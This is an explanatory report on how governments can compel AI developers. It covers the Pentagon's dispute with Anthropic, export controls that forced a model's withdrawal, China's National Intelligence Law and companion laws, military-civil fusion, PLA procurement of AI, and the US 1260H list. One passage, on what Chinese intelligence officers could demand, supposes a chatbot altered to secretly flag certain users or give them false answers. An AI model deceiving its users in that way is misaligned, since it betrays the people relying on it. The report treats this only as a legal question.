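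The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government has also appealed Lin's temporary order of March 26 to a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. Both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Anthropic's outside supporters in the D.C. Circuit included 149 former judges, retired senior military officers, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Rozenshtein, whose analysis of the DPA appeared in February, also filed a brief supporting the company.

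### What refusing cost

Anthropic broke no law by refusing. Neither court suggested it had a duty to accept the Pentagon's terms, and even the D.C. Circuit treated the refusal as a reason to stop using Claude, not as an offense. The company could publicly explain its decision, and the government filed its entire official record of the designation on the court's public docket.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Those losses would be far larger than the DPA's fines.

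The actual losses are harder to establish. Anthropic based its estimate on the assumption that the ban and boycott would remain in force, but Lin blocked them within a month. Government lawyers cited news reports that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her order was already protecting the company by then.

Some of the harm to Anthropic went beyond what the designations legally required. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and has no role in combat.

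The D.C. Circuit's ruling may renew such pressure. Blank Rome lawyers suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude for only a few office tasks may find it cheaper to drop the model than to prove that none of its output enters military work. The technology trade association CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision also leaves other contractors less certain about what might make them a supply chain risk.

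Anthropic could afford two lawsuits, but a startup that earned most of its revenue from defense contractors might have run out of money before either court reached a final decision.

### Export controls as a domestic license

The Commerce Department can pressure a developer that has no Pentagon contracts. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned to the market on July 1.

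Export controls are meant to keep sensitive products out of foreign hands. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. The department usually lists controlled items in published rules, but it can write to a single company and require a license for a particular product. In August 2022, for example, it told Nvidia to get a license before selling its most powerful AI chips to China.

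Suppose Commerce imposed such a requirement on a model sold online worldwide. The developer would have to block users abroad, and it might also have to block foreign nationals who work for American companies. Since it probably doesn't know the citizenship of millions of users, the safest way to comply would be to switch the model off for everyone. The order would formally concern exports, but the developer could not resume sales at home until it could reliably exclude foreign users or Commerce granted an export license.

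A developer would have some grounds to object. Commerce has long distinguished between exporting software and letting a customer use it remotely, and people who use an online model never receive its weights. But a developer that guessed wrong would risk fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years if the violation was willful. The 2018 act also exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets courts set aside unreasonable agency decisions. Lin relied on that law when she struck down the section 3252 designation. A developer challenging an export order would therefore have to argue mainly that the order violated the Constitution or that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

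OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model after the government asked it to. The company could legally have refused, but being forced to withdraw the model, even briefly, could have sent its customers to a competitor.

Lawfare's October 2026 analysis describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system. Although the government's testing framework is officially voluntary, a developer that releases a model over the government's objections may have to withdraw it. An openly enacted licensing law would normally specify the standards companies had to meet, the deadline for officials to decide and where to appeal, but developers have much less guidance under this system.

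There is a good security reason for the government to have some power of this kind. A model that can break into computer networks could help a hostile state, and officials may discover the danger only shortly before or after release. A temporary halt would give them time to examine the model. But the same power could also help officials obtain something unrelated to exports, such as looser restrictions on military use.

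The June action does not show that officials used export controls for that purpose. It came less than two months after the White House and Anthropic had begun discussing cooperation on Mythos, so it would be wrong to assume it was further punishment for the February refusal. It does show that Commerce can reach much more of a developer's business than the Pentagon can. A company can avoid a dispute over military contract terms by giving up military work, as Anthropic offered to do, but to avoid export controls in the same way, it would have to stop selling its best models to the public.

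## What does China's National Intelligence Law require of a company?

China's National Intelligence Law (NIL) requires companies and citizens to help the state's intelligence agencies and to keep that work secret. Anyone who obstructs the agencies risks up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution in serious cases, but the law sets no separate penalty for declining to help. It also has no procedure for asking a court to review a request. Lawyers disagree about how much the agencies can demand, because the law does not define its most important terms.

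### The duty to assist

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the law on June 27, 2017, and it took effect the next day. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025), a brief from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, describes it as China's first public law on intelligence work, but says it mostly confirmed existing practice, since Chinese citizens already had to cooperate.

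The best-known duty is in Article 7, which requires any organization or citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", as translated in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017). Organizations and citizens must also protect any intelligence secrets they know about. In return, the state promises to protect those who help.

This is a general duty, which Article 14 lets an intelligence agency turn into a specific demand. In the translation by China Justice Observer (2020), an agency "may require" any relevant organization or citizen to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation". For example, an officer could use Article 14 to ask a phone company for a customer's call records.

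The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) does not define "support", "assistance", "cooperation" or "intelligence work". Under Article 2, the purpose of intelligence work is to inform major national decisions and protect the country's important interests, which include state power, territorial integrity, public welfare and economic development. Tanner points out that almost any military, political, economic or technological issue could fit this description.

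Article 7 covers "organizations" without mentioning companies. A May 2017 draft explicitly listed enterprises, and analysts disagree about why the drafters removed them. Tanner thinks they were softening the law, though he doubts that this gives companies much relief. Carlsson thinks they chose a general word to cover every type of organization. Carlsson's reading fits better with later statements by Chinese officials and lawyers, who have defended companies on other grounds and have not argued that the law exempts them.

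Two articles limit the agencies' power on paper. Article 8 requires them to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organizations. Article 19 forbids them to exceed their powers or disclose business secrets. Neither lists anything an agency is barred from asking a company to do.

Article 10 lets the agencies use "necessary" methods and channels to work inside and outside China. It does not directly require companies to help them abroad. But the duty in Article 7 has no stated geographic limit, so the two articles together could support a request to a Chinese company about its foreign customers.

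### Access to premises and property

Under Article 16, intelligence officers with the right authorization and identification may enter restricted places, question people, and examine or obtain relevant files, materials and items. Tanner notes that Article 16's power over individuals, unlike Article 7's, isn't limited to Chinese citizens.

Article 17 gives intelligence officers priority in using an organization's vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and lets them requisition this property. If necessary, they can also set up their own workplaces and equipment there. Afterwards they must promptly return the property or restore it to its original condition, pay the required fees and compensate the owner for any losses. An agency could take over a company's office for a month under this article, but could not take ownership of it.

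Early news coverage focused on these powers of entry and requisition. According to Tanner, they were not especially new, because China's Counterespionage Law of 2014 and its Cybersecurity Law already contained similar ones. He was more concerned about the broad duty to assist.

### Who can make a request

Article 5 gives the law's powers to state security organs, police intelligence branches, and military intelligence. The state security organs are the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and its local offices. The law does not name individual services, as the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* points out.

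A mayor or an industry ministry official therefore can't use Article 14 to demand help from a company. That official might have other influence over the company or ask an intelligence agency to make the request.

Article 14 does not require an agency to put its request in writing, set a deadline or get a senior official's approval. Article 15 does require "strict approval procedures" before the agencies use technical surveillance. Tanner reported that, shortly before the law passed, a corporate cybersecurity specialist worried that officers could simply arrive at a firm's Beijing office, show their badges and demand technical help. An American agency must meet stricter formal requirements to place a rated order under the Defense Production Act (DPA).

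### Penalties and complaints

Article 28 sets penalties for anyone who breaks the law by obstructing intelligence work. The intelligence agency can recommend that the person's employer discipline them, and state security or the police can warn the person or detain them for up to 15 days. If the obstruction is a crime, prosecutors can bring charges under other laws. Article 277 of China's Criminal Law allows up to three years in prison for deliberately obstructing state security work, even without violence, if the consequences are serious.

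Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking intelligence secrets. The NIL's stated penalties fall mainly on executives and other employees, because the law does not set a fine for companies or let the agencies close them.

The law sets no separate penalty for failing to "support, assist and cooperate" under Article 7. Whether it compels a company to help therefore depends on what counts as obstruction, which Article 28 punishes but which, Tanner notes, the law does not define. Deleting records while officers are at the door would clearly qualify. If a manager declines to write new software for them, a lawyer could argue that this is a failure to assist and not obstruction. An intelligence officer could answer that the refusal stopped the work from going ahead. The text doesn't settle the question, so a manager who refuses risks being punished.

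Article 25 of the law provides compensation for property losses a company suffers by assisting intelligence work, and Article 9 offers rewards for major contributions. But the law has no equivalent to the immunity from lawsuits in section 707 of the DPA.

Article 27 gives individuals and organizations the right to report officers who exceed or abuse their powers. The authority that receives the complaint must investigate promptly and tell the complainant the result, and nobody may retaliate. Under Article 31, officers who abuse their powers face punishment. Tanner thinks companies may be able to complain only to the intelligence agencies themselves. The law has no procedure for suspending a demand during the investigation or for challenging it in court.

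### Must companies join in spying?

#### The case for a broad reading

Tanner argues that the law moved Chinese security legislation from "defense" to "offense". The Counterespionage Law had required companies and other organizations to prevent and stop spying against China. The new law also required them to help with China's own intelligence gathering.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, took a similar view when it stopped American carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company. In *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), the FCC found no apparent limit in Article 7 on the kind of help the government could demand. It concluded that Chinese agencies could reasonably use the law to make even Huawei's American subsidiary assist with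 cyberespionage.

The law does not mention stealing secrets, though some accounts suggest it does. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired*, a 2024 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, described the law as an announcement that China would compel its citizens and companies "to steal secrets from the rest of the world". Helping an intelligence agency can be as ordinary as lending it a room. But a company could also help with espionage by giving officers access to a foreign customer's network, and no article clearly forbids an agency from asking for that.

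#### The case for a narrow reading

The Chinese government accepts that organizations must assist intelligence work but denies that this makes them spy abroad. In March 2019, Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, said that China asks its companies to obey local laws when operating abroad. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) reported that Gu Bin, a legal scholar in Beijing, had recently defended the law in the *Financial Times*. *Lies and Truth about Data Security* (2021), from the Shanghai think tank SIIS, accused US officials of misreading the law with "malicious extensions and subjective assumptions".

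The most detailed defense came from Zhong Lun, a large Chinese law firm, in a 37-page opinion that Huawei commissioned and submitted to the FCC in May 2018. Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to make Huawei install backdoors (hidden ways into a network), that agencies may not make companies act against their legitimate interests, and that the NIL does not cover Huawei's foreign subsidiaries or employees outside China.

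This argument relies heavily on the phrase "according to law" in Article 7. Zhong Lun reads it to mean that officials who ask for help must stay within the limits set by Article 8 and by China's constitution, which protects privacy. On this reading, a request to sabotage a customer's network would exceed those limits, so Huawei would have no duty to obey it.

Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation website China Law Translate, has also argued that the law is weaker than many reports suggest. But he doesn't conclude that Chinese companies are safe from pressure, because the government's power over them doesn't depend on this one law.

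*Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* (Yang, 2019) quotes other lawyers who disputed Zhong Lun's claims. Lester Ross, an American lawyer in Beijing, called the point about backdoors "disingenuous" because it did not address how Huawei would have to cooperate with intelligence work. The law mentions hardly any specific kinds of help, so its omission of backdoors is weak evidence that it excludes them. Wang Congwei, a lawyer at a Beijing firm, said that Huawei could not refuse to assist with national security needs and investigations.

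Critics also questioned the opinion's independence. *Lawfare by proxy*, published by Sinopsis, a Czech project that studies China, pointed out that Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Communist Party secretary. Huawei had promoted a supportive review by the London law firm Clifford Chance, but the review carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law. These facts justify checking the opinion carefully, though they do not make its reading of the text wrong. Jacques deLisle, an American law professor, submitted a separate statement that largely supported Huawei's position.

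#### Who would enforce the limits?

Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, thinks the law's wording matters less than the lack of courts able to enforce it. In a response quoted in the blog post *Huawei* (2019), he wrote that the government can pressure a company in many ways besides prosecuting it. He called China "a Leninist state that does not recognize any limits to government power". He also noted that Zhong Lun had considered only demands from the central government, although provincial and local officials can make them too.

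Chinese courts are unlikely to give a company much protection. Clarke said in U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *Interview with Donald Clarke* that the courts see their job as limiting social disruption more than deciding who is legally right. The FCC cited Zhou Qiang, then China's chief justice, who had told courts to resist Western ideas of "judicial independence". Huawei had told the FCC that it could seek relief from a judge, but the legal expert it relied on conceded that his opinion did not account for political realities.

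Clarke's argument also weakens some of the claims made against the law. If the law's limits don't restrain the government, Article 7 is probably not the main source of the government's power either. Repealing it would leave a Chinese company with the same courts, ruling party and officials. Carlsson similarly attributes the difficulty of resisting official demands to China's power structure and customs, not to any statute.

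Zhong Lun's reading of the law is defensible in places, particularly on backdoors, which no article expressly requires. But the limits it describes would protect a company only if the company could get someone to enforce them against an intelligence agency. The record of refusals is better evidence of whether it could than the wording of the law.

#### Subsidiaries and staff abroad

The NIL's reach outside China is less certain. It has no territorial limit like that of the Cybersecurity Law, which covers networks "within the People's Republic of China" in the translation by CSET (2025). Carlsson thinks the NIL can cover the foreign subsidiaries of a Chinese parent company, since the parent can instruct them to cooperate. On her reading, it also covers a foreign company's Chinese branch but not the parent company abroad.

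Citizenship can matter as much as a company's location. Carlsson considers Chinese citizens bound by the duty even when they live abroad. The US counterintelligence agency NCSC (2023) warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese employees of American firms in China to assist Chinese intelligence services. Those services could therefore approach an engineer without going through the employer.

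Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, told Yang that the question of territory was "a red herring". He expected anyone who refused the state to face consequences regardless of the law. His warning is fair for a subsidiary whose owners and managers live in China, but less convincing for one run by local staff who have no family or property in China and whose own country forbids them to comply.

### The companion laws

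The National Intelligence Law (NIL) is one of several security laws China has passed since 2014. Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a guide for foreign businesses, describes the National Security Law as the overarching statute, with more specific laws for areas such as intelligence, espionage and data. Some of these laws set penalties for companies that refuse to cooperate, but the NIL does not.

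| Law | Who must help | What they must provide | Stated penalty for not helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Law (2015) | Citizens and organizations | Necessary support for security, police and military bodies | None of its own; it refers to other laws |
| NIL (2017) | Citizens and organizations | Support, assistance and cooperation with intelligence work | None, unless officials treat refusal as obstruction |
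| Cybersecurity Law (in force since 2017, amended in 2025) | Companies and others that run networks | Technical support for security agencies and the police | Fines for the company and the staff responsible |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Organizations and individuals that hold data | Data needed for national security or criminal investigations | Fines for the company and the staff responsible |

The National People's Congress's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) has a chapter on the obligations and rights of citizens and organizations. The duties it imposes are broad, and officials would normally rely on a more specific law to enforce them.

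The Cybersecurity Law is more useful than the NIL to an agency that wants something from a technology company. Tanner warned that it gives officials much more specific authority over company networks, including business and personal data, proprietary code and other intellectual property. Together, the two laws could therefore burden a company more than either would alone.

Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires organizations to cooperate when state security agencies or the police lawfully need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The agencies must first go through "strict" approval procedures. A company that refuses can be fined between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000). As with the DPA, the fine would hardly matter to a large developer, but it makes clear that refusing to hand over data is an offense.

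### How the US Supreme Court used these laws

The best-known American case involving these laws is *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok, the video platform, in the United States unless its Chinese-controlled parent, ByteDance, sold it. ByteDance, TikTok and a group of users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it on January 17, 2025, without a dissent.

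The Court accepted that Chinese law requires ByteDance to "assist or cooperate" with the government's "intelligence work" and to ensure that the government can access private data the company holds. It took this description mainly from a House of Representatives report. The main opinion does not name the NIL, quote its articles or discuss whether "according to law" limits the duty, so it does little to settle the dispute between Zhong Lun and its critics.

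TikTok did not seriously contest the scope of Chinese law either. It argued that China was unlikely to force it to hand over user data because the government had more efficient ways to get such information. The justices answered that they owed "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions about national security. The U.S. government needed only a reasonable inference, based on substantial evidence, that China might obtain Americans' data through ByteDance, not proof that it had already done so.

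The ruling shows that a broadly worded law can harm a company even if nobody uses it. ByteDance could not prove that it would never receive a request, and Congress did not have to wait for one. The US government had filed classified evidence in the lower court, but the justices said they did not rely on it.

Officials had also argued that China could secretly alter TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each user sees. DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024), a report from an Atlantic Council research group, warned that China's legal and informal powers over companies extend to changing their products. The Supreme Court upheld the law based on the concern about data and did not decide whether the risk of manipulation could also justify it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, praised the Court for not endorsing the manipulation argument, because people may disagree about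 whether something is covert manipulation or editorial discretion.

US courts are not an especially reliable guide to Chinese law. Clarke studied several dozen cases in which American judges had to assess the Chinese legal system, and found that the quality of the information the judges received made little difference to their decisions. The TikTok ruling is better evidence of how much American courts defer to Congress on national security than of what a Chinese agency can lawfully order.

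### What could an agency demand from an AI developer?

Suppose officers from a state security bureau visit a private AI developer in Shanghai that runs a chatbot with users in China and abroad. The strength of the officers' legal position depends on what they ask for.

#### User data

The officers have the strongest case when they ask for a particular user's conversations with the chatbot. Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law lets them require assistance, Article 16 lets them obtain files, and the Data Security Law allows fines for refusing to provide data. Lawyers told Yang that Huawei would find it especially hard to refuse a request for data stored in China.

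Storing foreign users' conversations in Singapore might not help if engineers in Shanghai can open them, because the officers can direct their request to the Chinese company without having to argue that the law covers its foreign subsidiary. The developer would be better protected if nobody in China had access.

#### Model weights

Model weights are computer files, so Article 16's power to obtain "files, materials and articles" probably covers them. Article 19 would not let a company withhold them as trade secrets, because it only forbids intelligence officers to disclose business secrets, not to obtain them. For some models the state would not need this power, because developers such as DeepSeek have published their weights for anyone to download.

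#### Engineers' time

An engineer who is a Chinese citizen has a personal duty to help under Article 7. Officers clearly could ask the engineer to spend an afternoon explaining how the company stores its records. It is less clear from the text whether they could demand a year of full-time work. Article 14 covers only "necessary" help, but it sets no maximum and lets the agency decide what is necessary.

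#### A changed model

The officers might instead want a version of the chatbot that secretly flags certain users or gives them false answers. This is similar to the backdoor that Huawei's lawyers said no Chinese law requires. The developer could argue that deceiving its customers would damage its legitimate interests, which Article 8 protects. The agency could call the change technical assistance under the NIL and the Cybersecurity Law. The laws' wording allows either argument, so the result would depend mostly on who had the power to decide.

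#### A new training run

Authority to order a company to train a new frontier model is much harder to find in the NIL. The work would first have to count as support for intelligence. A model for translating intercepted calls would probably qualify, since Article 22 directs the agencies to use science and technology to improve their analysis. A general-purpose model meant to help Chinese industry catch up with American developers would fit much less naturally, although officials could cite Article 2's reference to economic development.

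The agency would also need computing power. Article 17 would let it requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, including the company's data center building, but the article does not mention computers. An official could argue that servers are part of the site or count as communications equipment. Even then, the agency would have to return them after finishing the task and pay for their use.

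Article 12 is another reason to doubt that Article 14 lets an agency order any project it wants. It lets the agencies "establish cooperative relations" with organizations and entrust work to them, which sounds more like hiring a contractor than issuing an order. The agencies would have less need for this power if they could already order the work under Article 14. An agency could reply that it uses Article 12 for willing partners and Article 14 for unwilling ones.

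The law's text therefore clearly supports a demand for user data and probably supports one for existing model weights. An order to train a frontier model would require a much broader reading. To get such a model, the government could more naturally use a contract or, in an emergency, China's defense mobilization law.

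## How does military-civil fusion bring private AI firms into military work?

Military-civil fusion brings private AI firms into military work mostly by making that work easier to get and more rewarding. Chinese leaders carry out the strategy through plans, public money, procurement and shared technical standards. The strategy is not a statute, so a company breaks no law by ignoring an army tender. To compel a company, the state needs another basis, such as the National Intelligence Law (NIL) or, in a war or similar crisis, the National Defence Mobilization Law.

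### From integration to fusion

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced a policy of civil-military integration, which encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. He mainly wanted the defense industry to help the civilian economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, according to McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in 2015, and under him the civilian economy is also supposed to strengthen China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

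In January 2017 the Communist Party's leadership set up a Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development, with Xi as chairman, to coordinate the strategy. Other bodies did most of the practical work. The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND) licensed arms makers. A department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, oversaw equipment purchases. The Ministry of Science and Technology ran research programs, and many provinces and cities opened fusion offices and industrial parks.

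Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues could not establish why, but found that the underlying goals had not changed. One likely reason is that the United States had begun to treat a company's part in fusion as grounds for restrictions. Officials now prefer to speak of an integrated national strategic system, which IDSA's *China Pursues ‘National Strategic Integration’ for its Centenary Goals* describes as the successor to fusion.

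The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 uses the newer language. Chapter 56 is about consolidating "Integrated National Strategies and Strategic Capabilities", in the English translation published by WKO, Austria's chamber of commerce. According to Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, this is the first such chapter under Xi to discuss how the military should submit its requirements. If the process works, civilian suppliers could learn earlier what the PLA wants to buy.

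### How a private firm enters military work

Suppose a start-up in Chengdu sells mining companies software that recognizes vehicles in drone footage, and it wants to sell to the PLA too. It can do this in several ways.

#### Open tenders

The PLA advertises many unclassified purchases online, and the start-up can submit a bid as it would to a mining company. The PLA later publishes a notice that names the winner and up to three of the bidders, and usually gives the price. Some notices instead announce a purchase from a single supplier without competition.

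McFaul and colleagues give several reasons why companies compete even for small contracts. A supplier that does well may be invited to bid for work that the PLA does not advertise. Profit margins can be higher than in the civilian market, and registered military suppliers also get subsidies and some prestige. Companies that don't want these benefits can choose not to bid.

#### Licenses

The start-up needs further approvals for some military work. It needs a SASTIND license to develop or make anything on an official list of weapons and equipment, and a secrecy clearance to handle classified projects. Officials have tried to lower these barriers. In 2018 they cut the list from 755 items to 285, which let companies supply many components without a license.

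A license permits a company to do military work but doesn't order it to. But the secrecy clearance requires the company to let officials check its staff, premises and handling of documents.

#### State investment

The start-up may also attract public investors. A national fund for military-civil fusion, set up in 2018, has registered capital of 56 billion yuan (about $8 billion), and local governments invest too.

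McFaul and colleagues see the drone maker Sichuan Tengden as a good example of what Beijing wants from fusion. A former senior engineer at a state-owned aircraft design institute founded the company in 2016. The governments of Fujian and Guangxi soon made large investments, and Tengden signed cooperation agreements with several defense organizations. It later sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, the TB-001, which the force has flown on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Tengden was one of the first companies outside the state-owned sector known to have supplied the PLA with a complete weapons system. Nobody had to order Tengden to supply the PLA, since its founder came from the defense industry and military drones were its business.

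#### Laboratories and universities

Companies can also reach the military through joint research. In January 2018 Baidu, the search and AI company, set up a laboratory for intelligent command and control with a Nanjing institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics. The same institute won five AI-related military contracts in 2023 and 2024.

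Universities also connect the two sectors, because their researchers may work with private companies and the PLA at the same time. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has research agreements with state-owned aircraft and shipbuilding groups, and won 15 AI-related military contracts in those two years. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network linking sensors to weapons, and others were for tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones, according to a news report excerpted in OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. Tsinghua University, which has agreements with two state-owned missile and space groups, won seven such contracts.

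#### The "national team"

The Ministry of Science and Technology has picked well-known companies to lead particular fields of AI. Its first choices, in November 2017, were Baidu for self-driving vehicles, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. The press called them a national team. By 2019 the ministry had named 15 companies.

These were civilian assignments to build platforms that others could use. The military benefits indirectly, since software that transcribes a doctor's notes may also be able to transcribe an intercepted phone call. iFlytek Digital, a former iFlytek subsidiary, won 20 AI-related military contracts in 2023 and 2024, including one for a speech processing and translation system. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in the company in 2021, but McFaul and colleagues note that the new owners included iFlytek executives.

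### What the contract notices show

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from January 2023 to December 2024. They searched for Chinese keywords, then used a second set of keywords and an OpenAI model to check whether each purchase was AI-related. A person decided when the two methods disagreed. Their broad definition included language models, drones, virtual reality and data processing, and excluded only medical systems.

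At least 3,789 organizations submitted bids, and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, counting a subsidiary's contracts as its parent's. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned.

| | Nontraditional vendors | State-owned enterprises | Research institutions |
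|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations with at least two contracts | 243 | 40 | 55 |
| Contracts won | 764 | about 410 | 423 |
| Total stated value | $100.8 million | $242.9 million | $43.4 million |
| Average stated value | $170,048 | $747,340 | $161,438 |

(The study's other totals and averages imply the figures of 40 and about 410.)

Nontraditional vendors made up 72% of these repeat winners and won nearly half of the group's contracts, but only 26% of their stated value. Traditional suppliers also topped the ranking. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and CETC won 90. iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor with 20 or more.

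Most of the nontraditional vendors are small. Two-thirds started after 2010, including 73 between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was promoting fusion most actively. The leading ones after iFlytek Digital were PIESAT, which sells satellite data and combat simulation software, and the drone maker JOUAV.

The contracts are also small. About three-quarters of the notices listed a price, and those contracts totaled $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. A contract of that size can pay for a translation tool or a simulator but not for training a frontier model. The notices are good evidence that the PLA buys applied AI from commercial firms, but they do not show that it pays private developers to build the most capable general-purpose models.

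### What the notices leave out

"Nontraditional" vendors can have state investors. McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies disclosed about themselves, so they count Tengden as nontraditional even though two regional governments have invested in it. They accept that many of these firms almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

The study did not categorize the more than 1,200 organizations that won only one contract each, so the private share of all 2,857 contracts is unknown. The data also omit all classified purchases and some notices from the first four months of 2023. CSET judged in an earlier study that the PLA's spending on AI was roughly equal to the US military's, so the public notices probably cover only part of that spending.

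Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts on which their bids appeared, against 63% for state-owned enterprises. These figures are weaker evidence on competition than they first seem, because the notices name only the three most competitive bidders, so a small company that never ranked in the top three would not be counted.

The notices also do not show that fusion caused the change. China's private technology industry grew enormously in the same years, and the PLA might have bought more from it anyway. McFaul and colleagues do not resolve this question.

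A notice also does not show whether a company wanted the work. Thousands of organizations bid for contracts that most of them did not win, which looks much more like commercial interest than compulsion. Any pressure on a reluctant developer would probably be applied privately, outside the tender system.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and the firms' denials

Reports about China's best-known developers are harder to assess than the contract notices. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related organizations, and had provided services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not verify the records (Taipei Times, 2025). China's Defense Ministry called the report "slander and smear", according to Jiang's (2025) *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* in the state-run *China Daily*.

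The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from October 2025, found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools over six months. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a procurement document for a DeepSeek-based system to control a group of unmanned vehicles. These documents are strong evidence of what the PLA wants to use, but they do not establish who supplied it. Their number proves little about DeepSeek's own conduct, because a contractor can build a tool for the PLA on DeepSeek's published weights without the company's help or knowledge.

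The US official made a more serious claim, quoted in Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls*, that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported Chinese military and intelligence operations in ways that went "above and beyond open-source access". The official published no evidence for this. If it is true, DeepSeek was a volunteer or a contractor and was not compelled.

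Foreign companies can contribute to the same models. In January 2026, John Moolenaar, the chairman of a US House committee, wrote that the American chipmaker Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*).

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo claiming that Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, helped Chinese military operations against American targets. The memo also claimed that Alibaba provided the PLA with AI-related services and with customers' payment records and internet addresses, according to Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025). The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called the report "completely false", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Alibaba denies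 report it helps China's military target US*. Neither the memo's claims nor Alibaba's denial came with evidence that outsiders could check.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of the US defense authorization act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies". A company qualifies if the PLA owns or controls it, or if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor". Congress's definition of a contributor can cover a company that has a military production license, advertises on a military procurement platform, operates in a fusion industrial park, or is affiliated with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Chengdu start-up could meet several of these tests before selling anything to the PLA.

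On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added 65 entities to its 1260H list, including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, and removed ten, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had posted a similar version of the list in February and withdrawn it within minutes without explanation. Tencent had been on the list since 2025. By late June 2026, the list had 188 entities.

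The Pentagon cannot sign or renew contracts with listed companies, although listing does not impose formal sanctions. From June 30, 2027, the Pentagon also cannot buy their goods or services through its contractors, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains.

Alibaba sued the Pentagon in June. The Pentagon had called it a fusion contributor because of an affiliation with the industry ministry, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*. The Pentagon also alleged a connection with the government commission that oversees state-owned companies. Alibaba replied that it has no relationship with the commission and holds no military license. It argued that every company operating in China has to follow the ministry's rules and that "a regulator is not an affiliate", as quoted by Tang (2026) in *Alibaba sues the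 US Defense Department*. That is a good answer to the stated ground for listing, but it does not settle whether the PLA uses Alibaba's cloud or models.

When WuXi AppTec, a pharmaceutical research company, challenged its designation by the Pentagon in court, a federal judge found that the Pentagon had made elementary mistakes. Officials thought that a fund belonging to a state-owned aircraft maker held 5.32% of WuXi. The fund had actually invested 5.32% of its own portfolio in WuXi, and its stake in the company was about 0.001%. The Pentagon's evidence of a PLA connection was one clinical study at a military hospital. A European drug company was the applicant for that study, and a WuXi subsidiary had served as an outside laboratory. On August 7 the judge blocked the designation until the lawsuit ends, but left the Pentagon free to list WuXi again on accurate grounds.

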